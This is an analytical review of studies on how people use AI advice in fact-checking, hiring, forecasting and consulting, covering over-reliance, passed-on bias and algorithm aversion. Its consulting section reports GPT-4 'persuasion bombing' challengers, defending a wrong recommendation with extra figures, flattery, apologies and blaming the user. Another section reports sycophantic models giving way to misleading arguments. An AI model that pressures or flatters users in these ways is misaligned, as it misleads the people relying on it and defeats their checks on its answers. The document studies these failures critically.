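In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the same trade-off on about 3,500 online participants in 2024. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. In the main version, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. GPT-4o was a leading language model at the time.

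Seeing the AI's estimate did reduce their effort. They reported using outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw it and 69% when they didn't. They also spent about 40% less time when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. But they were right more often with the estimates (72.3%) than without them (68.9%), and the information they found for themselves was only slightly less accurate when they tried less.

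In Dell'Acqua's model, people are most accurate where the AI is least sure, because those are the cases they check. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse. Participants were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, and about 78% of the time when it gave an 81% chance, even though they spent longest on the 50% statements. If better information reduced people's effort enough to outweigh its benefit, a company could improve decisions by making the AI's estimates vaguer, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this would help.

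Participants could have been more accurate by using the AI more. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than the people it was helping. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own findings and beliefs. The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was close to 0% or 100% and left the uncertain statements to people, which raised accuracy to 74.9%.

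Agarwal and colleagues also estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own with web access. If people made the final decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Having people decide only the 13.9% of statements where they should do better than the AI would raise accuracy to 86.7%, barely above the AI alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If they check less because they know the newer model is better, accuracy could be lower than predicted.

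Fact-checking by laypeople differs from hiring in many ways, but this experiment is much larger than Dell'Acqua's. It suggests that people check less when AI seems sure of its answer, and that the resulting loss is usually smaller than the gain from better advice.

### Why vigilance becomes more expensive

Even if better AI improves decisions on average, an employer may still want someone to catch its rare mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying for that check gets more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

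Suppose checking an AI's recommendation costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always reveals the right answer. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays a bonus for each right decision. She can approve everything unread and still get the bonus whenever the AI is right, so checking earns her an extra bonus only when the AI is wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $4 per decision if the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time. An employer unwilling to pay that much may rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that reviewers will still check.

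*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes another reason why careful work may become more expensive. In its model, AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only a little easier. A manager who can get an acceptable performance review from a chatbot in seconds saves more by stopping there than she did when even a mediocre review took an hour. If the cost of the extra effort rises from $1 to $2, every bonus in the example above has to double. The paper shows that a company may then stop paying for careful work and offer lower-paid jobs that involve less judgement, even when careful work would create more value. The paper is theoretical, and its assumption about the difference in effort is based on earlier studies of tasks such as writing and customer support.

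The Wharton article also says that companies do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything. The bonus example shows why. If an AI is wrong on 15 applications in 100 and nobody can tell which, the reviewer needs a bonus of $6.67 for each right decision to make checking worthwhile. If all 15 mistakes fall among 30 applications that she can recognise, such as those from career changers, half of the AI's recommendations on those 30 are wrong. A bonus of $2 is then enough to make checking them worthwhile, and she doesn't need to check the other 70.

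## How biased recommendations affect hiring choices

Bias in an AI's recommendations is harder to catch by reading applications one at a time than a single wrong recommendation is, because each recommendation may look reasonable while the whole set favours one group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes 4 million applications to 150 employers that used the same company's AI to screen candidates. US regulators use a rule of thumb that flags a selection process if one group succeeds at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. By that rule, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the AI disadvantaged their group. The researchers found no such gap when they pooled all the jobs. The AI only labelled applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend", so the employers' staff could still have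 corrected the bias.

### The University of Washington experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct for bias in AI recommendations. Its 528 online participants in the United States each read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to men who were all Black, all Asian or all Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled each man's race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so the researchers could pick four of about equal quality for each job. Half of the 16 occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The other half, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

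The researchers made up the recommendations themselves, without using an AI, and showed them as green ticks and red crosses. Participants did the task four times, first without recommendations and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The neutral recommendations were for one white man and one man from the other group, while the severely biased ones were for both men of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three language models from 2023 and 2024 rank similar résumés, and copied the rates at which the models favoured white men, which they did for both low-paid and well-paid jobs.

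Some participants saw a moderate bias like that of the real models and a severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, with white men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones. The rest saw both biases reversed.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men of one race and one of the other. The researchers measured how often the two men of the same race were white.

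| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured white men | Well-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured white men | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
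| Severe bias, against stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Participants showed no statistically significant preference for either race when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same race as the AI. For well-paid jobs, severe bias towards white men raised the share of participants who favoured them from 49% to 90%, changing the outcome in about 41 of every 100 decisions.

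Participants had to pick at least one man from the other group, which limited how unequal the result could be, so the 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten of the men chosen were white. If 90% of participants picked both white men and the rest picked only one, each white man had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Without recommendations, all four had about a 75% chance. The others' chance was therefore about 58% of the white men's under severe bias and about 71% under moderate bias, both below the 80% threshold that regulators use.

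Participants' choices differed significantly from the AI's recommendations only when its bias was severe, so they seem to have followed it slightly less in that case. The University of Washington's announcement quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But arithmetic may explain some of the difference. Departures from the AI's advice all go the same way when it always favours white men, but partly cancel out when it favours them 74% of the time. If participants ignored one recommendation in ten at random, they would favour white men 90% of the time under the severe bias and 69% under the moderate one. The second figure is only five points below the AI's own rate, a gap that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

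### Taking a bias test first

The study also examined a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which employers already use in bias training. In this test, people sort words and faces or names into categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when white faces share a key with words like "capable" than when Black faces do, psychologists interpret this as an unconscious association between being white and having high status. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards.

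Participants who took the test first were more likely to choose against stereotypes. They favoured Black men for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, and the increase for Hispanic men was nearly the same. For Asian men, the change was in low-paid jobs, where participants favoured them about 13% less often.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. The effect also did not depend significantly on what the AI had recommended, so the test may have shifted people's choices in general without helping them resist a biased AI. If an AI already favoured Black men for a well-paid job, the same shift would widen the gap. The university's announcement that "bias dropped 13%" overstates the results.

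Participants' scores on the test didn't predict whom they chose. Spending five minutes sorting faces by race may have been enough to change their choices, by making them think about race or guess what the study was about. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might also work. The test is cheap enough for an employer to try, provided the employer also checks whether its reviewers choose differently afterwards.

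### People who thought little of the AI

After the task, 8% of participants called the recommendations poor and 15% called them unimportant to their decisions. Many of these participants had still shifted their choices towards the recommendations. When severely biased recommendations favoured non-white men for well-paid jobs, participants who thought the recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white men than they were without AI.

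Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when the severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues think people may recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. That is plausible, but this group was 15% of participants, or about 80 people, which leaves about 20 for each combination of job type and direction of bias. Only about 10 people in each combination called the recommendations poor. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

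Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) found a similar result among professional recruiters in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* Recruiters who received a recommendation at odds with the résumés judged it unreliable but were influenced by it anyway. The effect is hard to separate from ordinary error, because 36% of recruiters without any recommendation also chose the least suitable résumé. In both studies, reviewers' opinions of the AI would have been a poor guide to whether it had influenced them.

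### When following the AI costs nothing

The four qualified candidates in the University of Washington experiment were about equally good, so a participant who followed a biased recommendation gave the employer as good a shortlist as one who ignored it. A qualified man still lost an interview because of his race, which is discrimination but not over-reliance as researchers usually define it, since no single recommendation was wrong. A reviewer who checked every line of his résumé wouldn't have found a reason to object to the recommendation.

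Matching the candidates let the researchers isolate the effect of the AI's bias, but it also made the AI unusually influential. Participants had to leave out one of four good candidates and had little besides the AI's recommendations to base that choice on. Because these four were matched and the AI never recommended the only clearly weaker candidate, the experiment can't show how often people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI preferred someone else.

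Participants also had little reason to work hard at the choice, since they received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes however well they chose. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 trials. The researchers dropped those trials and 429 more, mostly because of a mistake in the recommendations shown to the first group of participants, leaving 1,526. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience didn't help to predict who followed the AI. The researchers set a time limit that allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to resemble real screening.

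### Recruiters at a Danish job site

Professional recruiters with real vacancies did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied gender bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can examine or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters examined the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695.

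Kaya and Bogers compared women's chances of being contacted with men's:

parity ratio = share of available women contacted / share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had equal chances of being contacted. At 0.7, if recruiters contacted 10 of every 1,000 men in the database for some set of jobs, they contacted 7 of every 1,000 women. For the AI alone, the researchers assumed that Jobindex had contacted the AI's top suggestions for each vacancy, taking as many as the recruiter actually contacted.

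| Who chose the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – those they took from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – those they found in their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

The AI was the most biased against women, and the recruiters who examined its list were the least biased. If those recruiters had simply combined the AI's choices with the kind made by recruiters who skipped the list, their ratio would have been between 0.699 and 0.813. Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the list first makes recruiters' own searches fairer, though they couldn't tell how.

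But the recruiters chose which lists to examine, partly according to how difficult the vacancy was and which industry it was in, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratio in the AI's own suggestions was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters examined the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. So women were already about 0.03 better off in the AI's suggestions for the first set, and the gap between the two groups of recruiters was only 0.041. (The paper's text gives that gap as 0.063, which doesn't match its table.) Much of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and AI may come from which vacancies recruiters chose to examine.

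Another explanation for the 0.876 is that recruiters who had already contacted some men from the AI's list had fewer suitable men left to find. The figures also imply that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list, so the "combination" consisted mostly of people recruiters had found themselves.

Comparing choices for the same vacancies gives the clearest evidence that recruiters corrected the AI. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates whom recruiters took from its list had a ratio of 0.791. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio also rose as they considered candidates more closely, from 0.687 for those they saw in search results to 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Yet the search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters may not have been trying to help women. They may have judged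 candidates by criteria that happened to disadvantage women less than the AI's did, or they may have noticed gender in the fuller CVs.

The ratio doesn't measure discrimination as directly as matched résumés do, because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. A month with many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. When calculated separately for each of the 87 job categories, the ratio was below 1 in about 85% of them. It was 0.73 in childcare, where women held 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men held 75%. Vacancies with higher ratios drew slightly more positive replies from candidates, so favouring women didn't appear to hurt Jobindex's results. The study doesn't show whom the employers hired.

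### When a reviewer corrects, passes on or adds bias

Most of these results would follow if reviewers sometimes took the AI's advice and otherwise made their own choices. The bias in the final choices would then fall between the AI's and the reviewer's. A reviewer less biased than the AI would correct only part of its bias, and a more biased reviewer would add to it. In the University of Washington experiment, people who had favoured neither race on their own followed the AI nearly all the time, so their choices were nearly as biased as the AI's.

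Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found all three effects among 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. Without AI advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. One group received advice from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and another from an AI that ignored gender and nationality.

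The reviewers followed both AIs equally rarely. When an AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed a coin. Even so, the biased AI turned their preference for women into a preference for men, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI removed their bias in favour of women, but their choices still favoured Germans even though its recommendations didn't. Most reviewers would have earned more by following either AI every time.

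These professionals may have followed the AI less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did because they had money at stake and because their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave them other reasons to choose. The European Commission's own summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A reviewer who rarely follows an AI can still pass on enough of its bias to reverse the result.

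In another experiment, reviewers corrected part of the AI's bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave 260 German-speaking participants scores for eight applicants and let them change the scores. In one version, applicants with Turkish names scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants who saw these biased scores changed them more than participants with unbiased scores did, and on average narrowed the gap of up to ten points by about four points more. About 60% of them didn't notice the bias when asked about it, and people with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were less likely to notice.

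*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, a German experiment from 2022, found that people can move away from the AI's preference. Participants were less likely to choose a foreign candidate if the AI recommended that candidate. The researchers suspect algorithm aversion. They had hoped the recommendations would reduce discrimination, but participants without AI were already choosing many foreign candidates.

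The type of AI model can affect reviewers' choices even when they can't tell which type they are using. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, asked online participants to pick the four people in a given occupation from eight short biographies, half of them women's. Participants found 58% of the right people on their own, averaged over six occupations. They found 66% with advice from a neural network that found 85%, and 72% with advice from a simpler model that found 83%. They followed the simpler model more, although the screen looked the same in both cases. One type of model reduced gender bias in the final choices, and another increased it.

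An employer can't predict from an AI's bias how its reviewers will respond to the recommendations. But if the employer keeps those recommendations, it can compare each group's success rate before and after review, separately for each kind of job. The Stanford figures show that an average across jobs can hide bias against Black applicants in some of them, and it could also hide a reviewer's failure to correct that bias.

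## How chatbot advice changes business forecasts and strategy

Managers can question a chatbot about its sales forecast or strategy, which they can't do with a score from a hiring tool, but they may still miss bad advice. In two well-known experiments, executives and consultants did worse with a chatbot than without one. Both experiments used tasks the AI was poorly suited to, so they are better evidence of how a chatbot can mislead people than of how often it does.

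### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Participants saw a chart of the price, which had risen steeply, and each made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone forecast again.

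In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out less accurate than their first, and the discussion group's turned out more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to. Decimals are an odd measure of confidence, though, because someone who adds a 4% rise suggested by ChatGPT to a price of $118 gets $122.72 without necessarily feeling more confident.

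Whether the extra optimism was a mistake depended on one stock's price in one month. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $100. After the changes, the ChatGPT group would average $105.11 and the discussion group $97.80. If the stock had then ended the month above about $101.46, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer, and the same answers from the same executives would have led to the opposite conclusion. People who forecast the same price on the same day also tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 of them don't provide 300 independent tests of accuracy.

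The experiment also compared people working alone with people working in groups. Some of the discussion group's improvement may have come from averaging, since discussion pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle and errors in opposite directions cancel out. There was no control group that made a second forecast without any advice. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend consulting AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues, which sounds sensible, but neither group in the experiment tried this.

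The rise in optimism has better support than the loss of accuracy. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave language models past returns and price charts and asked them for short-term forecasts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models' forecasts continued the trend and were too optimistic overall. The models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. According to Princeton's notes on a talk by Green (2026), models extrapolated more strongly than people do when asked about the stock market as a whole. Prompts that told the model to reason step by step, use a statistical model and beware of extrapolating removed at most a third of the effect.

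The notes also report that the models extrapolated just as much from changes in cash flow as from share returns. So if a sales manager asks a chatbot for a forecast after three good months, it will probably predict a fourth. That may be right, because sales trends often last longer than share-price trends. But if every manager in a company asks the same chatbot, their forecasts may all be wrong in the same direction, whereas errors partly cancel out when managers make their own forecasts.

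### A business case chosen to mislead the AI

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They ran the experiment in 2023 using GPT-4 as of April, then the most capable model available, and released a first version of the paper that September. The "jagged frontier" is their name for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, where two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides.

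About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers more than 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of a clothing company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers tested the case beforehand and adjusted it so that GPT-4, given the instructions and both files, would reach the wrong conclusion. The firm gave the consultants good reason to try hard by counting their performance towards their bonuses and telling supervisors who had done best.

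| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, about 19 percentage points below the 84.5% for consultants without it. (The paper's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%.) On net, GPT-4 led about 19 in every 100 consultants to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. About 16 would have been wrong anyway. The other 65 chose the right brand even though GPT-4 would have recommended a different one if asked directly.

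Consultants trained with videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively did worse than those who simply had access to it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The result fits with Gillespie and colleagues' survey, in which employees with AI training reported more careless use, but the reason is unclear in both studies. The trained consultants also finished fastest, which doesn't prove that they checked less, since GPT-4 could save them time by drafting the memo to the chief executive.

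Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each memo for coherence, meaning how clear, persuasive and well-reasoned its argument was. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right recommendations written without it scored about 6. A chief executive who went by the quality of the argument would have tended to prefer the wrong advice. These scores are evidence that Dellarocas's worry about AI making every performance review sound equally confident also applies to these memos.

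The experiment can't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers used only one such case and chose it because GPT-4 failed on it. They acknowledge this limit and note that a new model can make any given task one that AI handles well. Current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and could probably solve a case that depends on a few interview notes. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to find a harder case, and the drop in accuracy might be larger or smaller.

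It is probably still hard to tell which tasks AI does badly. Many of the consultants didn't recognise that this task was one of them, even though the work was familiar. Newer models do badly on fewer tasks, which gives people less reason to watch for such tasks. But overruling a newer model is also more likely to be a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues estimated in their fact-checking study that giving people the final say would make a leading model of mid-2026 less accurate. A company guided only by the consulting experiment might therefore tell its staff to doubt the AI when they should follow it.

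### When consultants questioned GPT-4

Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's answer by questioning it in the chat. When they checked a fact, pointed out an inconsistency or disagreed, GPT-4 usually replied with more arguments and data for the same conclusion. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues, who analysed these conversations, call this persuasion bombing.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants, the combined size of the two groups that had GPT-4 for the clothing case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from Kellogg's university, MIT, reports that 72 of them tried to validate the AI's output and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. The prompts probably came from all 244, since 72 people would have had to write about 60 each in half an hour. If only those 72 tried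 to validate the output, seven in ten consultants never challenged the answer in the chat, although some may have checked it against the spreadsheet instead.

Walsh describes three stages in how GPT-4 responded when a consultant challenged its recommendation. It first gave more statistics to support the recommendation. If the consultant kept pushing, it also apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be thorough, but did not change the recommendation. After further questions, its replies combined several kinds of appeal.

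The researchers sorted the replies using Aristotle's three means of persuasion. Appeals to credibility included showing calculations, apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and blaming the user for not supplying data. Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the first answer. Appeals to emotion included repeating the consultant's wording, writing "we", and agreeing with the consultant's assessment.

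Sorting replies this way shows what they contained, but a good answer would have many of the same features. A consultant who questions a correct recommendation also wants to see the calculations and comparisons behind it. These replies were harmful because the recommendation was wrong, which the researchers knew because they had chosen a case that GPT-4 got wrong. The case therefore can't show whether GPT-4's arguments were more forceful for wrong answers than they would have been for right ones. The escalation may also partly reflect the length of the conversations, since each follow-up question brings another reply and more room for different tactics.

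It is also unclear how many consultants GPT-4 persuaded. Randazzo told Walsh that people accept the output because the AI persuades them or wears them down, but Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their answers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* states only that the flood of unrequested data "could overwhelm them". The accuracy figures don't show how many were persuaded, because they combine the consultants who questioned GPT-4 with the larger number who apparently didn't. The questioners could even have done better than the rest. To count the consultants GPT-4 persuaded, researchers would need to compare what each one believed before and after the exchange. Without that comparison, there isn't enough evidence to support Stackpole's headline about manipulation.

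Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model. This matters because developers have since released many newer models, and how a chatbot responds to disagreement depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Downes also doubts that the case had a correct answer. This objection is weaker because almost 85% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand, which suggests that the evidence pointed clearly to it.

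### Chatbots that give way

Newer evidence shows a seemingly opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user too readily. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, reports that even cutting-edge models can give in to users who persist with misleading arguments. The underlying paper, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), examines whether models, over several rounds of argument, keep a right answer when the user argues against it (robustness) and drop a wrong one when the user corrects it (adaptability).

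The two findings needn't conflict, because they come from different models and different kinds of pushback. When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify its figures, it could respond with more figures, whereas a user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer gives the model an argument for that answer. GPT-4 also agreed with the consultants a good deal in its replies. It could write that a consultant's assessment was correct and then repeat its original recommendation, so someone reading quickly might think it had changed its conclusion.

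For a manager, both habits cause the same problem. Asking "are you sure?" tells her something only if the chatbot keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and she challenges every answer. If r is the share of right answers it keeps and w the share of wrong answers it keeps, then

chance that a kept answer is right = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2w)

The table applies this to four imaginary chatbots. The last column gives the chance that a chatbot's first answer was right, given that the chatbot abandoned it.

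| Chatbot | Keeps right answers (r) | Keeps wrong answers (w) | Right, if it keeps its answer | Right at first, if it changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always defends itself | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Often gives way | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Tells its right answers from its wrong ones | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Gives way when right, defends itself when wrong | 40% | 95% | 63% | 98% |

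The manager learns nothing by challenging the first two chatbots. She would want the third. With the fourth, she would do better to believe the opposite of what the challenge seems to show. The persuasion bombing study concerns w, since GPT-4 was wrong on the clothing case, and the evidence on misleading arguments concerns r. Nobody has shown that one model has both faults to this degree, but a manager who has seen only one kind of evidence can't rule it out.

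The sales manager is also more likely to challenge answers she dislikes. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether to promote her account executive and it recommends him, but she had hoped to promote someone else. She objects that his figures come from a territory he took over in a good year. If the chatbot then withdraws its recommendation, she may feel that an independent adviser has confirmed her view, when it may only have repeated her objection. If it gives three more reasons to promote him, she may drop a sound objection. Her sales records would show whether the territory explains his figures, but the chatbot's reply might not.

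The objection gives the chatbot a fact it may not have had, so changing its answer could be reasonable. But the chatbot might also change its answer just because she sounded displeased. It may write "you're right" in either case, so she can't tell from those words why it changed its answer.

Kellogg and her colleagues suggest checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI system to criticise the first. The argument for checking outside the chat is stronger. The answer to the clothing case was in the interview notes, and most of the consultants without AI, who had to work through the files themselves, found it. A second AI system may make the same mistake as the first, especially if both work from the same incomplete material.

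### When a manager has two AI advisers

A manager may have both her company's forecasting software and her own chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* tested how people combine the two in the City Manager Game, which 69 participants played online for a university course. In each round, they forecast a number, such as how many applications a city grant programme would receive, then saw advice and forecast again. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The game therefore tests how people respond to those labels and numbers, not to a real conversation with a chatbot.

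When participants saw advice from both AIs, this formula fitted their final forecasts best:

final forecast = 0.35 × own first forecast + 0.37 × organisation's AI + 0.28 × personal AI

Someone who first guessed 200, then saw forecasts of 300 from the organisation's AI and 250 from her own AI, would settle on about 251. When participants saw only the organisation's AI, they gave it a weight of 0.65 and again kept 0.35 for their own forecast. Adding the second AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight people gave the first without changing the weight they gave themselves. These estimates are rough, because the 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79 and the rounds used different tasks.

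The game doesn't show which adviser people prefer, because the ranking depends on how weight is measured. When advisers were shown one at a time, participants gave more weight by this method to the organisation's AI (0.65) than to the personal AI or the human expert (0.55 each). But by the usual weight of advice, averaged over participants, they gave the organisation's AI the least weight (0.38, against 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert). The first method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the participant's own forecast.

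When participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's forecast, they obtained it 51% of the time if the code had four characters and 25% if it had ten. Much of that drop came from people who tried but ran out of time. When they had eight seconds to type ten characters, 31 of 58 attempts failed. Participants also split into those who usually wanted the advice and those who didn't. Over the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 of the 69 obtained it both times and 28 neither time, far more than would be expected if everyone had been equally likely to look. Opening a chatbot at work is easier than typing a code under a time limit, but an employer still can't assume that each of its managers consults one at the average rate.

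That matters if the company tries to correct for the chatbot's influence. Suppose the right forecast is 300, the manager's own first estimate is also 300, and her chatbot suggests 250. If the company's software recommends 300, the formula puts her final forecast at 286. To get her to 300, the software would have to recommend about 338. But if she never opens the chatbot, and weighs her own estimate and the software's in the same proportion as before, a recommendation of 338 leads her to forecast about 319. The paper proves that a company can avoid this error only when it knows whether she will consult the chatbot, and that the error is largest when the chance of her doing so is somewhere between 0 and 100 percent.

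The researchers tested a simple version of this correction by moving the organisation's recommendation as far above the right answer as the personal AI's was below it, or as far below when the personal AI's was above. In the rounds that allow a fair comparison, participants' final answers were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the organisation's advice was unadjusted. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the correction works, calculating it requires knowing the right answer, and a company that knew the answer could give it to its managers directly.

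The participants didn't know that anyone had shifted the advice. An employer that did the same to its managers would be giving them forecasts it believed to be wrong. Comparing the software's recommendations with managers' final decisions would also no longer show who was more accurate, because the recommendations wouldn't be the software's best estimates.

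## When managers and workers reject AI advice

The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's shares would have done better, on average, if they had kept their first forecasts. In other settings, people do worse when they keep their own answer. Some misjudge the software, while others think it is probably right but reject its advice because they worry how accepting it would look to a boss.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

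In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion in a two-stage admissions game. Participants read eight facts about a past business-school applicant, such as work experience and test scores, and forecast that person's success as a percentile of the class. In the first stage, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Others watched a statistical model's forecasts, some did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their pay for all ten forecasts in the second stage, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

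Participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it beat them. Across the five studies, the model did better for 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts. Seeing themselves make larger mistakes than the model didn't make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

The model's record makes participants' loss of confidence in it easier to understand. In the first study, its forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and came within five percentiles only 18% of the time. If the applicants were spread evenly over the class, guessing the 50th percentile every time would have missed by about 25. Participants were right that the model was poor, but they mistakenly thought they were better, when their own forecasts missed by 27 percentiles on average.

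But people also abandoned a model that was more accurate than they were. In another version, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about four ranks out of 50 and participants by more than eight, yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

These participants got feedback within seconds. Managers seldom get it that quickly unless a mistake is obvious. If personnel software credits an employee with a client he never had, the sales manager sees the mistake at once. She could give up on the software over that mistake without ever learning how good its recommendations are.

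### Letting people change the answer

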